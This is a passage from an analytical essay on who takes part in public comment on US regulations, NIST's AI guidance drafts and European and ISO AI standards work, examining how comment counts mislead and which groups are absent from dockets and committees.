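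CEN also counts formal opinions on European drafts, separately from ordinary comments. Four organisations that represent consumers, environmental groups, trade unions and small businesses may file these opinions during the enquiry or the final vote. They filed 57 in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before. Of these, 38 were favourable, 15 were not, and four were abstentions. Unlike silence, an abstention is recorded, and CEN knows which organisation made it.

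The Commission collects feedback on its planned laws and policies through its own website, Have Your Say, which does not host the public enquiries on CEN and CENELEC drafts. The number of responses on Have Your Say also varies widely. A 2018 consultation on ending seasonal clock changes drew 4.6 million replies, most of them from Germany, while the proposal for the AI Act drew about 300 pieces of feedback in 2021. Neither figure helps much in estimating how often consultations draw no response, because both initiatives were prominent and that rate depends on the obscure ones. The European Court of Auditors reviewed a sample of the Commission's consultations in 2019 and called for better outreach to citizens.

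### How counts go wrong

All of these figures depend on accurate counts. For a question about silence, the worst errors are those that record zero comments when some were submitted.

A docket can look empty because the agency never posted the comments it received. GAO's 2019 review found that some agencies keep part of their comments outside the public system, for example in email archives. This matters for NIST, which has accepted responses by email as well as through Regulations.gov. Officials also withhold some comments, and *Science Use in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2015) lists the reasons Regulations.gov gives, including private information, inappropriate language and near-copies of a campaign letter. It adds that some comments appear several months after the agency received them. A docket that looks empty the week after the deadline may therefore still gain comments.

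A count of zero comments can also mean that nobody collected the data. Spangher and colleagues list 108 proposed rules and no comments for the US Postal Service, but none of the 16 comment systems they searched belongs to the Postal Service, so the zero is most likely a gap in the data. They also list no comments for the National Science Foundation, but it has only two proposed rules in their counts, and that zero could be real.

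Some agencies don't know how many comments they receive. As of March 2018, 128 federal agencies did not use Regulations.gov, though most of them issued less than one proposed rule a year. GAO asked four of the more active ones how many comments they had received over five years, and two could not provide a number. GAO also chose not to publish the totals from Regulations.gov after finding that some were wrong. Official totals can be too high or too low. For Immigration and Customs Enforcement, Spangher and colleagues had 231,125 readable comments, while the official total was 153,310.

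Duplicate comments cause the largest disagreements between counts. When a campaign sends the same letter many times, some agencies post every copy, and others post one example and note how many they received. Depending on which number researchers use, their totals for the same agency can differ widely, as three counts for the EPA do.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
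| Judge-Lord | The five busiest EPA dockets only | Dockets numbered 2010 to 2017 | 12.9 million |
| Fan and Yao | 6,145 EPA dockets | 2010–2022 | 786,197 |
| Spangher and colleagues | 5,268 EPA dockets with at least one comment | 2016–2026 | 585,966 |

Five dockets can't contain sixteen times as many comments as the whole agency received over a longer period. Judge-Lord's totals probably include everyone who signed a bulk submission, while the other two sources count the records that the EPA posted. A petition with 100,000 signatures would then count as 100,000 comments in Judge-Lord's totals and as one in the others.

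Counting signatures also makes the skew look more extreme, which partly explains the 99 percent figure. Among 10.8 million records posted on Regulations.gov, Spangher and colleagues found that 73 percent had no near-copy in the collection, while 424 groups of 1,000 or more near-identical comments made up 20 percent. The largest group, about 98,000 copies, came from a 2017 review of national monuments. Their method misses letters that campaign software has reworded, so the true share of campaign mail is higher. Whether one counts signatures or posted records, a small number of campaigns supplies a large part of the total.

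Counting each petition signature as a separate comment does not change which dockets are silent, because a petition leaves at least one record either way. It does inflate the average number of comments, which makes a quiet draft look far more unusual than it is.

Text searches miss unreadable comments. Fan and Yao found that 56.8 percent of comments to the EPA consisted only of an attachment, so a search of the text box would miss more than half. Among the agencies that Spangher and colleagues examined, NIST had the lowest share of comments with usable text, at 43 percent. A researcher who searched NIST's dockets for "facial recognition" and found nothing could not conclude that nobody had raised it.

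The public counter on Regulations.gov has a different weakness because it adds to its total however many people a commenter claims to represent when attaching a file. Two analysts tested this in July 2026 and described the result in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026). They chose a land-use planning notice with 310 comments and filed one comment on behalf of 999,999 people, the highest number the form accepts. The next day the site showed over a million comments received, with 301 posted.

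The analysts grew suspicious because news outlets, including the New York Times, were reporting 500,000 comments on a proposed OMB regulation about federal grants. OMB had posted about 50,000, and the pace of receipts and postings did not fit a backlog of 450,000. In a reply to the post, a researcher who had audited bulk claims from 2005 to 2020 wrote that reputable organisations had not inflated their numbers, because they would not want an agency to catch them lying. That makes gross exaggeration less likely in older data, but it offers little protection where anyone can type in a number, since a single filing can make a docket with few comments look like a mass protest.

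Some comments did not come from the people named on them. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) reports a survey of people whose email addresses appeared on comments to ten agencies between 2013 and 2017. Depending on the agency, 5 to 30 percent said they had not sent the comment. At eight of the ten agencies, most comments had no email address, so the survey could not reach those senders. In a docket with two or three comments, a single false one makes up a third or half of the apparent response.

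When a US rule appears to have drawn no comments, the best check is usually the final rule itself, because agencies tend to state in the introduction how many comments they received, including those sent by email. NIST guidance and European drafts have no equivalent that a reader can rely on, so the practical course is to ask the issuing body how many comments it received, by which routes, and whether its figure counts letters or signatures.

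## Who comments on United States rules and NIST's AI documents

A docket can hold hundreds of comments but none from whole groups of people the rule affects. To find out who is absent, researchers have gone through dockets for binding rules and sorted each commenter by type. Nobody seems to have done this systematically for NIST's AI documents, although NIST publishes enough to begin.

### Commenters in three agency programmes

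The most detailed study, *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021), followed 125 rules through their whole development. These were almost all the rules that three programmes issued between the early 1980s and 2009: 38 EPA rules requiring manufacturers to test chemicals for toxicity, 39 workplace rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and 48 broadcasting rules from the FCC.

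Each agency keeps an index of the documents in a rule's docket. The researchers recorded every contact with outsiders listed in these indexes, with its date and the type of person or organisation involved. Law students then read the agencies' published replies to significant comments and coded whether each comment asked for more or less regulation and whether the agency accepted it. The researchers also wrote a dozen case studies. They gave little weight to mass letter campaigns because they wanted to study exchanges of argument.

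| | EPA chemical tests | OSHA workplace rules | FCC broadcasting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 38 | 39 | 48 |
| Average comments per rule | 8 | 154 | 40 |
| From companies and trade associations | 89% | 66% | 67% |
| From public interest groups | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| From labour groups | no separate figure | 6% | no separate figure |
| From academics | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| From individuals | almost none | 11% | 21% |

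The figures for FCC comments leave out two rules that drew thousands of letters from individuals. With those included, individuals would supply over 86 percent of FCC comments, so the apparent mix of commenters depends heavily on how a researcher treats those two unusual rules.

Public interest groups took no part at any stage in 31 of the 38 EPA rules, and no more than one commented on any rule. Competing groups did not oppose each other on any issue in the 38 comment periods. Someone who read only the comments could mistake this lack of conflict for general agreement about chemical testing, when the people exposed to the chemicals were not represented.

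Wagner and colleagues regarded these rules as a likely worst case. The rules were highly technical and cost industry less than $10 million each. A search of news archives found six articles on the testing programme in general and none on an individual rule. Public interest groups with small budgets had little reason to comment on these rules rather than better-known ones.

OSHA's rules were often just as technical, particularly those on toxic substances, but at least one labour group commented on 87 percent of them. Commenters openly disagreed on more than half of the issues and were unanimous on only 4 percent. OSHA also held live hearings at which participants could question each other's witnesses, and it set no tight deadlines. Its median comment period was 83 days for health rules and 101 for safety rules, against 61 for the EPA tests. (The title of the article's table wrongly calls these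 figures numbers of comments.) Unions had a strong reason to follow the rulemaking because their members would breathe the substances.

Individuals commented on 62 percent of the FCC rules, usually in small numbers and in their own words. Companies took opposite sides more often than in the other programmes. For example, over-the-air broadcasters fought satellite firms over a method for predicting signal strength because it would decide which households could receive satellite service. A single "industry" category hides such conflicts, so the 67 percent share for business at the FCC includes companies that wanted different things.

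None of this shows that a docket was representative, because the researchers had no list of everyone a rule affected. They could tell that a process was clearly undemocratic when an obvious group was missing, but they could not confirm that a process was democratic.

### Earlier counts

Earlier studies of US environmental rules found that public interest groups took part in roughly half of the proceedings. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution issued from 1994 to 2009. Each rule set limits for one type of plant or process, such as boat manufacturing or coke ovens. Industry commented on all 90 rules and supplied 81 percent of the comments. Public interest groups commented on 48 percent of the rules and averaged 2.4 comments per rule, compared with 35 from industry.

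They also summarised older work in which Cary Coglianese studied 25 significant EPA rules from 1989 to 1991 and found that businesses took part in 96 percent of them and national environmental groups in 44 percent. Maureen Cropper and her co-authors found that environmentalists took part in 49 percent of EPA's decisions to cancel pesticide uses between 1975 and 1989. Because these findings come from different programmes and years, I find their agreement that environmental groups take part about half the time fairly convincing for environmental rules, but I would hesitate to extend the figure to other subjects.

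The record is less clear on ordinary citizens. *Rulemaking in the Shade* reports that Marissa Golden's 1998 study of commenters on federal rules found citizens engaged in five of eight rules, while Wagner and colleagues report that it found no citizen engagement in five of eight. The two articles share two authors, but they can't both be right, so Golden's figure should be taken from the original study.

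### Whether one-sided comments produce one-sided rules

One-sided dockets would matter less if agencies corrected for missing voices, but researchers disagree about whether agencies do. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business supplied 57 percent of the comments and public interest groups 6 percent. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules, while other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as the share of business commenters rose.

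The air toxics study points the same way. EPA made changes in response to slightly more than half of the significant issues that commenters raised, and 83 percent of the changes weakened the rule. Rules with more industry comments had more weakening changes. One weakness in the evidence is that EPA seldom says who asked for a change, so the researchers assumed that industry was behind every weakening and public interest groups behind every strengthening. Another is that their student coders agreed poorly on some measures. The reliability score for changes that favoured the public interest was 0.36, and the researchers treated 0.75 as adequate.

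According to the 2021 study, EPA rejected 56 percent of the comments on its chemical tests and accepted 24 percent, even though almost nobody opposed the commenters. The coders couldn't classify the rest. About two thirds of OSHA's comments came from industry, yet 51 percent of its changes made rules stricter and 42 percent made them looser.

Where the coders could tell the direction of a change to the EPA's chemical tests, 91 percent of the changes removed or weakened a requirement, so the EPA result doesn't prove that the agency stood up to industry. An agency can refuse most of what one side asks for and still move towards that side when nobody asks for anything else. At OSHA, unions and academics argued against industry's position. I think that best explains the difference between the two agencies, although OSHA's staff may also have discounted industry comments because they knew that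 the docket was lopsided.

Other studies suggest that influence depends on who lobbies together. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 rules under review at OMB. It found that a rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but found no such effect when only public interest groups did. Maraam Dwidar, in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, reported that agencies respond most to coalitions of different kinds of organisations. If Dwidar is right, a group that stays out of a docket weakens its allies' case as well as its own.

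The number of comments is a poor guide to influence, and a docket full of letters from citizens can overstate their side's influence. Judge-Lord notes in *Policy Influence* that public interest coalitions run most mass comment campaigns, while members of Congress side disproportionately with business-led coalitions. He also finds that coalitions with more support in Congress are more successful.

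### Contact before the proposal

Much of the argument takes place before the comment period opens. US courts require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, one the public could have anticipated from the published text. If an agency changes the proposal too much, it has to take comments again. Agencies therefore try to settle most questions before they publish a proposal, and they talk to the companies that have the technical information.

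For the air toxics rules, Wagner, Barnes and Peters used docket indexes to count contacts with EPA before each rule was proposed. On average, industry had 84 informal contacts per rule, such as meetings, calls and letters, compared with nine for state regulators and 0.7 for public interest groups. Another 86 exchanges per rule came from EPA's formal requests for information. Companies that received a request knew that a rule was coming, but an environmental group that received nothing might not have known.

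Coglianese interviewed a company official who described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation and explanation. The company gave it to EPA before the agency had really started its own process, and the official thought it had "a tremendous impact". The public comments several years later would not show any of this, and the company might well have little left to say by then.

The chemical tests followed a similar pattern, with an average of 28 recorded contacts before the proposal, eight during the comment period and 15 afterwards. The charts in Wagner and colleagues' paper don't quite support their claim that industry dominated the earlier stage even more heavily than the comment period. Companies and trade associations made up 68 percent of participants before the proposal and 89 percent of commenters. Other government bodies account for the difference, as they made up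 27 percent of participants at the earlier stage. Public interest groups were scarce at both stages, at 4 and 5 percent.

Only 21 percent of recorded participation at OSHA came before the proposal, and only 9 percent at the FCC. Differences in record-keeping explain some of that gap, but not all of it. EPA had told its staff in 1983 to log contacts with outsiders, whereas OSHA logged much less. While OSHA was working on its formaldehyde rule, one of its senior officials met monthly with a lawyer for the industry's trade association. Union representatives asked for meetings several times and got no reply. None of these discussions appear in the docket index, so a reader would see no sign there that the unions had tried to take part.

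Lobbying before an agency proposes a rule can prevent a comment period. Susan Webb Yackee argues in *Ex Parte* (2012) that interest groups sometimes shape what an agency proposes and sometimes block an item from its agenda. A blocked rule has no docket, so the people who would have wanted it have nowhere to comment.

In a programme with heavy early contact, a firm that doesn't comment may already have got what it wanted, so its silence is harder to interpret. Only three of the 38 chemical test rules ended in a legal challenge to their substance. This could be because companies had got what they wanted early, or because their remaining objections were weak.

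### The AI RMF and the drafts of April 2024

The early stages of NIST's AI work have been more public than those of EPA's rules were. NIST issued an open request for input on the AI RMF in July 2021, then held three workshops and released two drafts before publishing the final version in January 2023. According to MeriTalk (2023), a government technology news outlet, NIST director Laurie Locascio said at the launch that NIST had "heard from more than 240 organizations" in industry, academia, civil society and government.

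Two hundred and forty organisations is a respectable number for voluntary guidance, but without a breakdown it is hard to use as evidence of who took part. "Heard from" could cover a long written comment or a remark at a workshop, and 200 of the 240 could have been companies. The figure also doesn't show what the organisations wanted, and it would have been the same if 50 of them had objected to the framework's voluntary approach.

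At the same launch, Alondra Nelson, a senior White House science official, said that developers too often build AI tools "without the input or consent of the people whose lives they will touch". Nelson praised NIST for doing better, but organisations are only a partial substitute for those people. A bank's customers, for example, may have had no organisation representing them among the 240, and the total alone is not enough to tell whether they did.

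The commenters' names are available for a later document. On 29 April 2024 NIST posted four AI drafts for comment: the Generative AI Profile that Texas law now refers to, a guide to secure software development, a paper on labelling AI-generated content, and *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, known as AI 100-5. NIST's notice (2024) set a deadline of 2 June for all four, which was 34 days after the posting and 26 days after the notice appeared in the Federal Register. NIST accepted comments by email, by post and through Regulations.gov, and refused any submitted with a request for confidentiality.

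NIST's list of submitters (2024) for AI 100-5 has 38 entries, 36 of which can be classified by name. The table below groups them by type of submitter, regardless of opinion. Companies are submitters that sell goods or services, including consultancies and public benefit corporations. Trade associations have mainly companies as members. Civil society means nonprofits that argue for a public cause. People who filed under their own names count as individuals, even if they work in the industry.

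| Type of submitter | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard, Lockheed Martin |
| Trade associations and industry groups | 10 | Business Roundtable, TechNet, USTelecom |
| Civil society groups | 5 | EPIC, World Privacy Forum, Control AI |
| Individuals | 5 | Bob Marcus, Olu Oniyinde |
| Research institutes outside universities | 2 | RAND, UL Research Institutes |
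| Governments | 1 | Tennessee's attorney general with 13 states |
| Universities | 0 | |
| Unclear | 1 | SPRING Group |

Business supplied 22 of the 36 named entries, or 61 percent, though several classifications are doubtful. Conjecture is a company, but it works on AI safety and its views may be closer to those of the campaign group Control AI than to Microsoft's. The Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group and the Alliance for Trust in AI count here as industry groups because most of their members are companies. UL Research Institutes is a nonprofit linked to a business that tests and certifies products. "Wiley" could be a publisher or a law firm, but the count is the same either way.

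If the three doubtful business entries were reclassified as non-business, and the unclear and unnamed entries were not businesses either, the business share would fall to 19 of 38, or half. If UL and all the unclear and unnamed entries were businesses, it would rise to 26 of 38, or 68 percent. The list is thus about as business-heavy as the OSHA and FCC dockets and less so than EPA's. Civil society made up 14 percent of the named entries, a larger share than in any of those programmes. One entry can also represent many people, as with the joint filing by Tennessee and 13 other states.

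The list includes no universities, trade unions, civil rights groups, or organisations of patients, disabled people or consumers, although EPIC and the World Privacy Forum work on some of the same problems as civil rights groups. The draft was about international engagement, yet none of the named submitters is a foreign government or a foreign standards body. The five people who filed under their own names may include academics.

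These gaps apply only to AI 100-5. A union that cared about AI at work would more naturally have commented on the Generative AI Profile, which had its own email address and could have received quite different comments. Anyone who wanted to know who had accepted the Texas defence would have to check the comments on that draft too.

By 27 May, four weeks after the drafts went up, NIST had received only one of the 38 comments on AI 100-5. It had seven by the end of May, and 26 arrived on the last day. NIST listed four more that missed the deadline, one of them by 16 days. Anyone who checked in late May would have found near silence, though the final list was ordinary.

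### The 2026 request on AI agents

In the third case, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked in January 2026 for information on how to secure AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf. NIST's request (2026) was open for 60 days, until 9 March, and accepted comments only through Regulations.gov. The online docket should therefore be more complete than in 2024, when people could submit comments in several ways.

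Scott Wallsten and Sarah Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reviewed the responses in *Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026). They counted "over 80 substantive comments" and linked to filings by 71 separate organisations and projects. Under the same sorting rule, 39 of the 71 are companies, including Google, Amazon, Anthropic and JPMorgan Chase, and 12 are trade associations or industry bodies, for a business share of 72 percent. Five are university groups, including ones from Princeton and Johns Hopkins, so academics were more visible here than for AI 100-5. The remaining 15 include think tanks, small technical projects, California's privacy regulator and Japan's national body for SC 42.

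Nobody seems to have published the total number of comments in the whole docket. Among the filings that Wallsten and Lam list, the highest document number is 0532, on Amazon's comment. Regulations.gov numbers the items in a docket roughly in sequence, so NIST probably received several hundred submissions. But the sequence also covers NIST's own documents and can include items that never appear in public, so 532 isn't a count of comments. If most of those numbers belonged to comments, about one in six comments would be "substantive".

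The review doesn't explain what made a comment substantive, and it missed some serious ones, including the Integrity Institute's *Response to CAISI Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* and the filings of two coalitions described in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. The 71 filers it lists include no trade union and no consumer, civil rights, disability or patient organisation, but one of these could easily be among the submissions it left out. Showing that they were silent would require searching the docket, including attachments.

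Most of the listed filers agreed that NIST should add material on agents to its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. Trade associations asked for voluntary guidance that doesn't prescribe particular methods. The Box Commons, a small organisation outside the list, objected to the terms of the discussion. Its *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) argues that an agent can be technically secure and still do great harm through its behaviour, and that NIST's focus on security leaves this out. Whatever the merits of the argument, it shows how a question can shape its answers, since the other filers agreed on how to secure agents, which is what NIST had asked about.

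### Does technical guidance need other commenters?

NIST could reasonably reply that guidance on securing software needs comments from people who build, run and attack software. Its announcement (2026) asked for input from agent "deployers, developers, and computer security researchers, among others", and it mostly got that. Cognition AI, one of the filers, argued for isolating agents in virtual machines because containers, the lighter alternative, share the core of the host's operating system. A patients' organisation would have little to add on such a question. The chemical test rules also support the reply, since an EPA staff member told researchers that companies knew far more than the agency about the toxicity of their own products.

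I find this convincing for questions like Cognition's but much less so for others in the same docket. Several companies discussed when a person should have to approve an agent's action. One of them, Docusign, gave the example of an agent renewing a million-dollar contract without approval. Where to require approval depends partly on who bears the loss when that check fails. Customers and employees know something about that, and they may want approval required at different points than the company that pays for it does.

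OSHA's experience is also evidence that groups outside industry can comment usefully on technical subjects. In the rules that Wagner and colleagues examined closely, OSHA accepted comments from academics and nonprofits five to ten times as often as it rejected them. It accepted industry's comments no more often than it rejected them. These results show that expertise is available outside the regulated companies, at least in a field like occupational health, where universities and unions have built it up over decades. They don't show that people without such expertise can improve a technical text.

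The reply is weakest for AI 100-5, because that document was a plan for how the United States should take part in writing international AI standards, which is more a question of policy and diplomacy than engineering. Even the most technical guidance may have effects that aren't technical. Wallsten and Lam expect lawsuits, government purchasing and insurers to give a NIST standard on agents practical force. They also point out that only one filer, the App Association, directly raised the danger that guidance designed around the largest firms could shut out small developers.

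## Who takes part in European and ISO work on AI standards

NIST published a list of the people and organisations that commented on AI 100-5, so anyone can check whether a trade union was among them. No comparable list exists for European and ISO drafts. Comments go through national standards bodies, the committees keep their papers internal, and even the European Commission says it has no official figures on whom the experts in JTC 21 represent. Most of what outsiders know comes from two headcounts that appear to contradict each other and from the file of a complaint to the European Ombudsman.

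### The route for an outsider's comment

A patients' group in Lyon that wanted to change a JTC 21 draft would have to wait for the public enquiry and then send comments to its national body, AFNOR, but it would not need to be a member. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), any stakeholder in a CEN-CENELEC member country may comment, although some countries close their consultation before the European deadline.

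AFNOR's own AI committee would normally decide which comments to send on with the French vote. The comments reach JTC 21 on a standard form that identifies the sender by country code, so the drafters would see a remark from France and might never learn that patients had made it. If the French committee rejected the remark, no European body would see it, and JTC 21 could say in good faith that no patients' group had objected. Because the form identifies senders by country, nobody could sort the commenters by type, as Wagner and colleagues did with US dockets, even with full access to JTC 21's comment file.

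The route into SC 42 is the same, except that an ISO ballot replaces the enquiry. Even JTC 21's experts use it. ETUC reported that before an ISO-led draft on logging (the recording of events in an AI system) went to ballot in November 2025, JTC 21 invited its own experts to work with their national bodies on the response.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), a letter to a campaign group that had asked about secrecy in JTC 21, points out that anyone interested can also register with their national body and ask to take part. Participants can read the drafts, the minutes and the list of members, but they have to keep most of this confidential. CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate on the work, and the code of conduct tells experts not to reveal other participants' identities or employers when they use information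 from outside the official minutes.

In its letter, the European Commission gave data protection and copyright as the reasons for keeping minutes and lists closed. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it added that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards.

The public can get some information about JTC 21's work from its website and LinkedIn group, and from ETUC's newsletter, which has about 500 subscribers and reports on the progress of each draft. Newsletter readers can learn that a draft on bias exists and roughly when to expect it, but not what it would require.

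### Two counts of JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO), a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, published its count in January 2025. It had identified 143 people in JTC 21. According to Euronews (2025), 54 of them represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, which makes 55 percent together. CEO put academia at 16 percent and civil society at 9 percent. Converted into people, its count looks like this:

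| Group in CEO's count | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia | about 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | about 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | about 29 | 20% |

Microsoft and IBM had four people each on the committee, Google at least three and Amazon two. Together, these four American companies had about as many people there as all of civil society.

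CEO told the Commission that its research had "identified" the 143, without explaining how. No public list gives affiliations, so CEO must have pieced them together from other sources, a method that tends to find people who advertise their role. The Commission replied that more than 200 experts were on the register, so CEO had found at most about 70 percent of them. If the register had exactly 200 names, the corporate share could be anywhere from 39 percent, if none of the missing people came from companies or consultancies, to 68 percent, if all of them did.

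The count alone therefore can't prove that corporate members were a majority. But the Commission conceded in the same letter that industry "still represents the majority of participants", and called this a functional feature of technical standards.

On 14 March 2025, JTC 21's Inclusiveness task group, which ETUC chairs, launched a questionnaire on the nationality, gender and interests of the committee's experts. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that the results showed civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, but it gave no response rate. The results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, and ETUC's newsletter listed the survey's topics but no numbers.

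Within 13 months the Commission went from saying that industry was the majority to saying that everyone else was. The membership may have changed, but the categories probably explain more of the difference. CEO grouped consultancies with companies, whereas a self-employed consultant filling in a questionnaire might well choose "independent". Moving the 24 people from consultancies out of the corporate group in CEO's count of 143 leaves companies with 38 percent and everyone else with 62 percent, so both of the Commission's statements could be true of the same people.

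Whether consultants should be counted as industry depends on who pays them, which neither count records. One consultant may advise a large AI developer while another audits systems for hospitals. CEO asked the Commission to make consultants declare their interests and clients, which would be a far better basis for classifying them than either label.

The missing response rate could also matter a lot. In a hypothetical committee of 200 experts, 110 come from industry. If 40 percent of the industry experts and 60 percent of the others answer, there are 44 forms from industry and 54 from everyone else, so non-industry experts make up 55 percent of the answers but only 45 percent of the committee. Such a gap is plausible because people who care about inclusiveness have more reason to answer a questionnaire about it, but nobody outside the committee can check whether it happened.

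Both figures count participants, which is a rough guide to influence. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the quality management and risk management standards. ANEC, the European consumer body for standards, has experts in every working group. ECOS, the environmental coalition, mostly observes. A large company can pay someone to attend every drafting call, which would give it more influence than one place on a register suggests. The committee has data that would help, because the questionnaire covered how much time experts commit, but it hasn't published them.

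Neither count shows which countries don't take part. JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 had about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, according to ETUC. CEN's 34 national members will all have to adopt the standards JTC 21 produces, but at least 12 of them had nobody registered. Some of those may have followed the meeting through its documents.

The Commission's defence of industry's role is reasonable but incomplete. Companies are the main users of these standards, and a committee without them would probably write requirements that nobody could apply. But under the AI Act, standards are also meant to protect fundamental rights. Galvagna's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that standards organisations seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret those rights.

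Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights now take part in JTC 21. The Commission says civil society experts are clearly more numerous there than in other product-safety work. But committees on lifts or toys have less need for such experts, since they seldom have to decide what counts as discrimination.

### The enquiry on the quality management standard

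EN 18286, known as prEN 18286 until its approval, was the first standard requested for the AI Act to reach public enquiry. Its working group agreed unanimously on the draft text on 14 October 2025, and the enquiry ran from 30 October to 22 January 2026. Adam Leon Smith writes in the newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21 could comment, in addition to the national bodies.

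An outsider could easily have got the dates wrong. The law firm CMS told its readers that the enquiry would end on 27 December, nearly four weeks before the European deadline. This may have been the closing date in one country, or a mistake. In Germany, DIN (2026) published a version in German and English on 20 February, four weeks after the European enquiry closed, and took comments on it until 20 April. Copies cost at least 149.80 euros, though DIN also runs an online portal for reading and commenting on drafts. The Greek standards body put the English text, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), on its own drafts platform.

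A German who commented in March was too late to influence Germany's enquiry vote, unless DIN had already held a round on the English text. The comment could still have shaped Germany's position on the final version. It would be wrong to count that person as silent just because they had not commented by 22 January.

CEN-CENELEC do not seem to have published how many comments the enquiry on EN 18286 received, how many came from outside the committee, or how each country voted. Because members approved the standard, the enquiry vote must have met the thresholds, but these exclude abstentions, so it could have passed with wide support or with many members abstaining. The published information therefore doesn't show whether stakeholders backed the standard or ignored it.

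Descriptions of the draft, including those by CMS and in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, presented it as a standard for organisations of any size that place AI systems on the market. The final scope, as iTeh Standards reproduces it, is instead aimed primarily at organisations that provide high-risk AI systems. ANEC, which represents consumers, lists a comment on a change of scope for this draft in its *List of comments 2026* (2026).

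The narrower scope fits the AI Act, which requires a quality management system only from providers of high-risk systems. With this scope, a company selling an ordinary chatbot is no longer among the main intended users. No public record shows who asked for the change or whether ANEC supported it. If the committee made the change after the enquiry and treated it as technical, the ordinary rules would have led to a second ballot. The change therefore makes it somewhat more likely that members voted twice on this standard.

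Approval came quickly. iTeh lists a vote that closed 20 weeks after the enquiry did, and Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption to 12 July 2026.

### Later drafts, and what happens before an enquiry

Several other AI drafts were open for comment at about the same time. Except for the opening date of prEN 18286 and the entry for prEN 18228, the dates below come from ETUC's newsletters:

| Draft | Subject | Opened | Closed |
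|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18274 | Competence of AI ethicists | 18 September 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | 30 October 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | 18 November 2025 | 10 February 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | 20 November 2025 | 12 February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Human oversight | 24 November 2025 | 16 February 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | May 2026 | |

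From 24 November to 11 December 2025, an organisation that wanted to comment on every open draft had five to read at once. JTC 21 planned to add three more early in 2026, two on the trustworthiness of AI systems and one on conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the law. As with prEN 18286, no comment totals for these enquiries seem to be public.

Risk management is probably the subject in the table that matters most to people affected by AI systems, and it caused more argument inside the committee. In December 2025 the working group was going through more than 400 "reconsideration requests", which, judging by the name, ask it to reopen settled points. It hoped to finish the draft that month, but CEN-CENELEC's members did not receive it, as *AI Risk Management* (2026), until May. A low number of comments on the draft would not show that it was uncontroversial,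 because many of the people with objections had already spent months raising them in meetings whose minutes are closed.

The Commission also does much of its checking before outsiders see a text. At the Copenhagen meeting, its representatives confirmed that they would assess every requested standard before its public enquiry to see whether it could later qualify for citation in the Official Journal. When they reviewed a working draft on cybersecurity, they found enough problems that the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. Companies similarly contact the EPA before it proposes a rule, but here the early contact comes from a public authority looking for legal defects. Citizens who comment during the enquiry are responding to a text that has already received serious criticism, which they cannot read.

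Some experts in the working groups also objected when the Technical Boards sped up the procedure by allowing drafts to skip the Formal Vote, and the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of their concerns. ETUC's newsletter reports this without naming the experts or describing their objections, and the official announcement doesn't mention the objections at all.

### Dissent on the record

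Formal opinions, which CEN counts, leave a record of disagreement. ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have been able to file them since 2017, and SBS since September 2024. Opinions are not votes, but CEN's *2025 Report to the European Commission* commits its technical bodies to consider each one and give its sender feedback, particularly when the opinion is unfavourable.

Fifteen of the 57 opinions CEN received in 2025 were unfavourable, which suggests that consumer and labour groups do more than approve what industry writes. These totals cover all of CEN's work, including playgrounds and building materials, and do not list AI separately.

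ANEC, one of the four, lists ten favourable and seven unfavourable formal opinions for early 2026. The favourable ones cover products such as loft ladders, football goals and lighters. The unfavourable ones all concern electrical appliances, including tumble dryers, cooking ranges and water-bed heaters.

ANEC also commented on drafts about AI trustworthiness, on ISO/IEC 42001, and on changes of scope for the risk management and quality management standards. None of these entries has an opinion number, but ANEC may still have formally opposed an AI standard in that period, because the list is incomplete. Its unfavourable opinions at the enquiry stage begin at 003, dated 6 February, so two earlier ones are missing. The enquiry on prEN 18286 had closed two weeks before, so one of the missing opinions could concern that draft, but both could also be unrelated to AI.

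In the same list, ANEC recorded "disagreement and abstention" on a standard for reclined cradles and infant swings. CEN's annual totals would count such an opinion as an abstention, so nobody reading them could tell the disagreement from indifference.

A formal opinion is therefore good evidence that a group objected, but the absence of one is poor evidence that it didn't. Only four organisations can submit these opinions. Equinet and 5Rights take part in JTC 21 but are not among the four, so their disagreement goes into internal papers or, through a national body, into a comment labelled with a country code.

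### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

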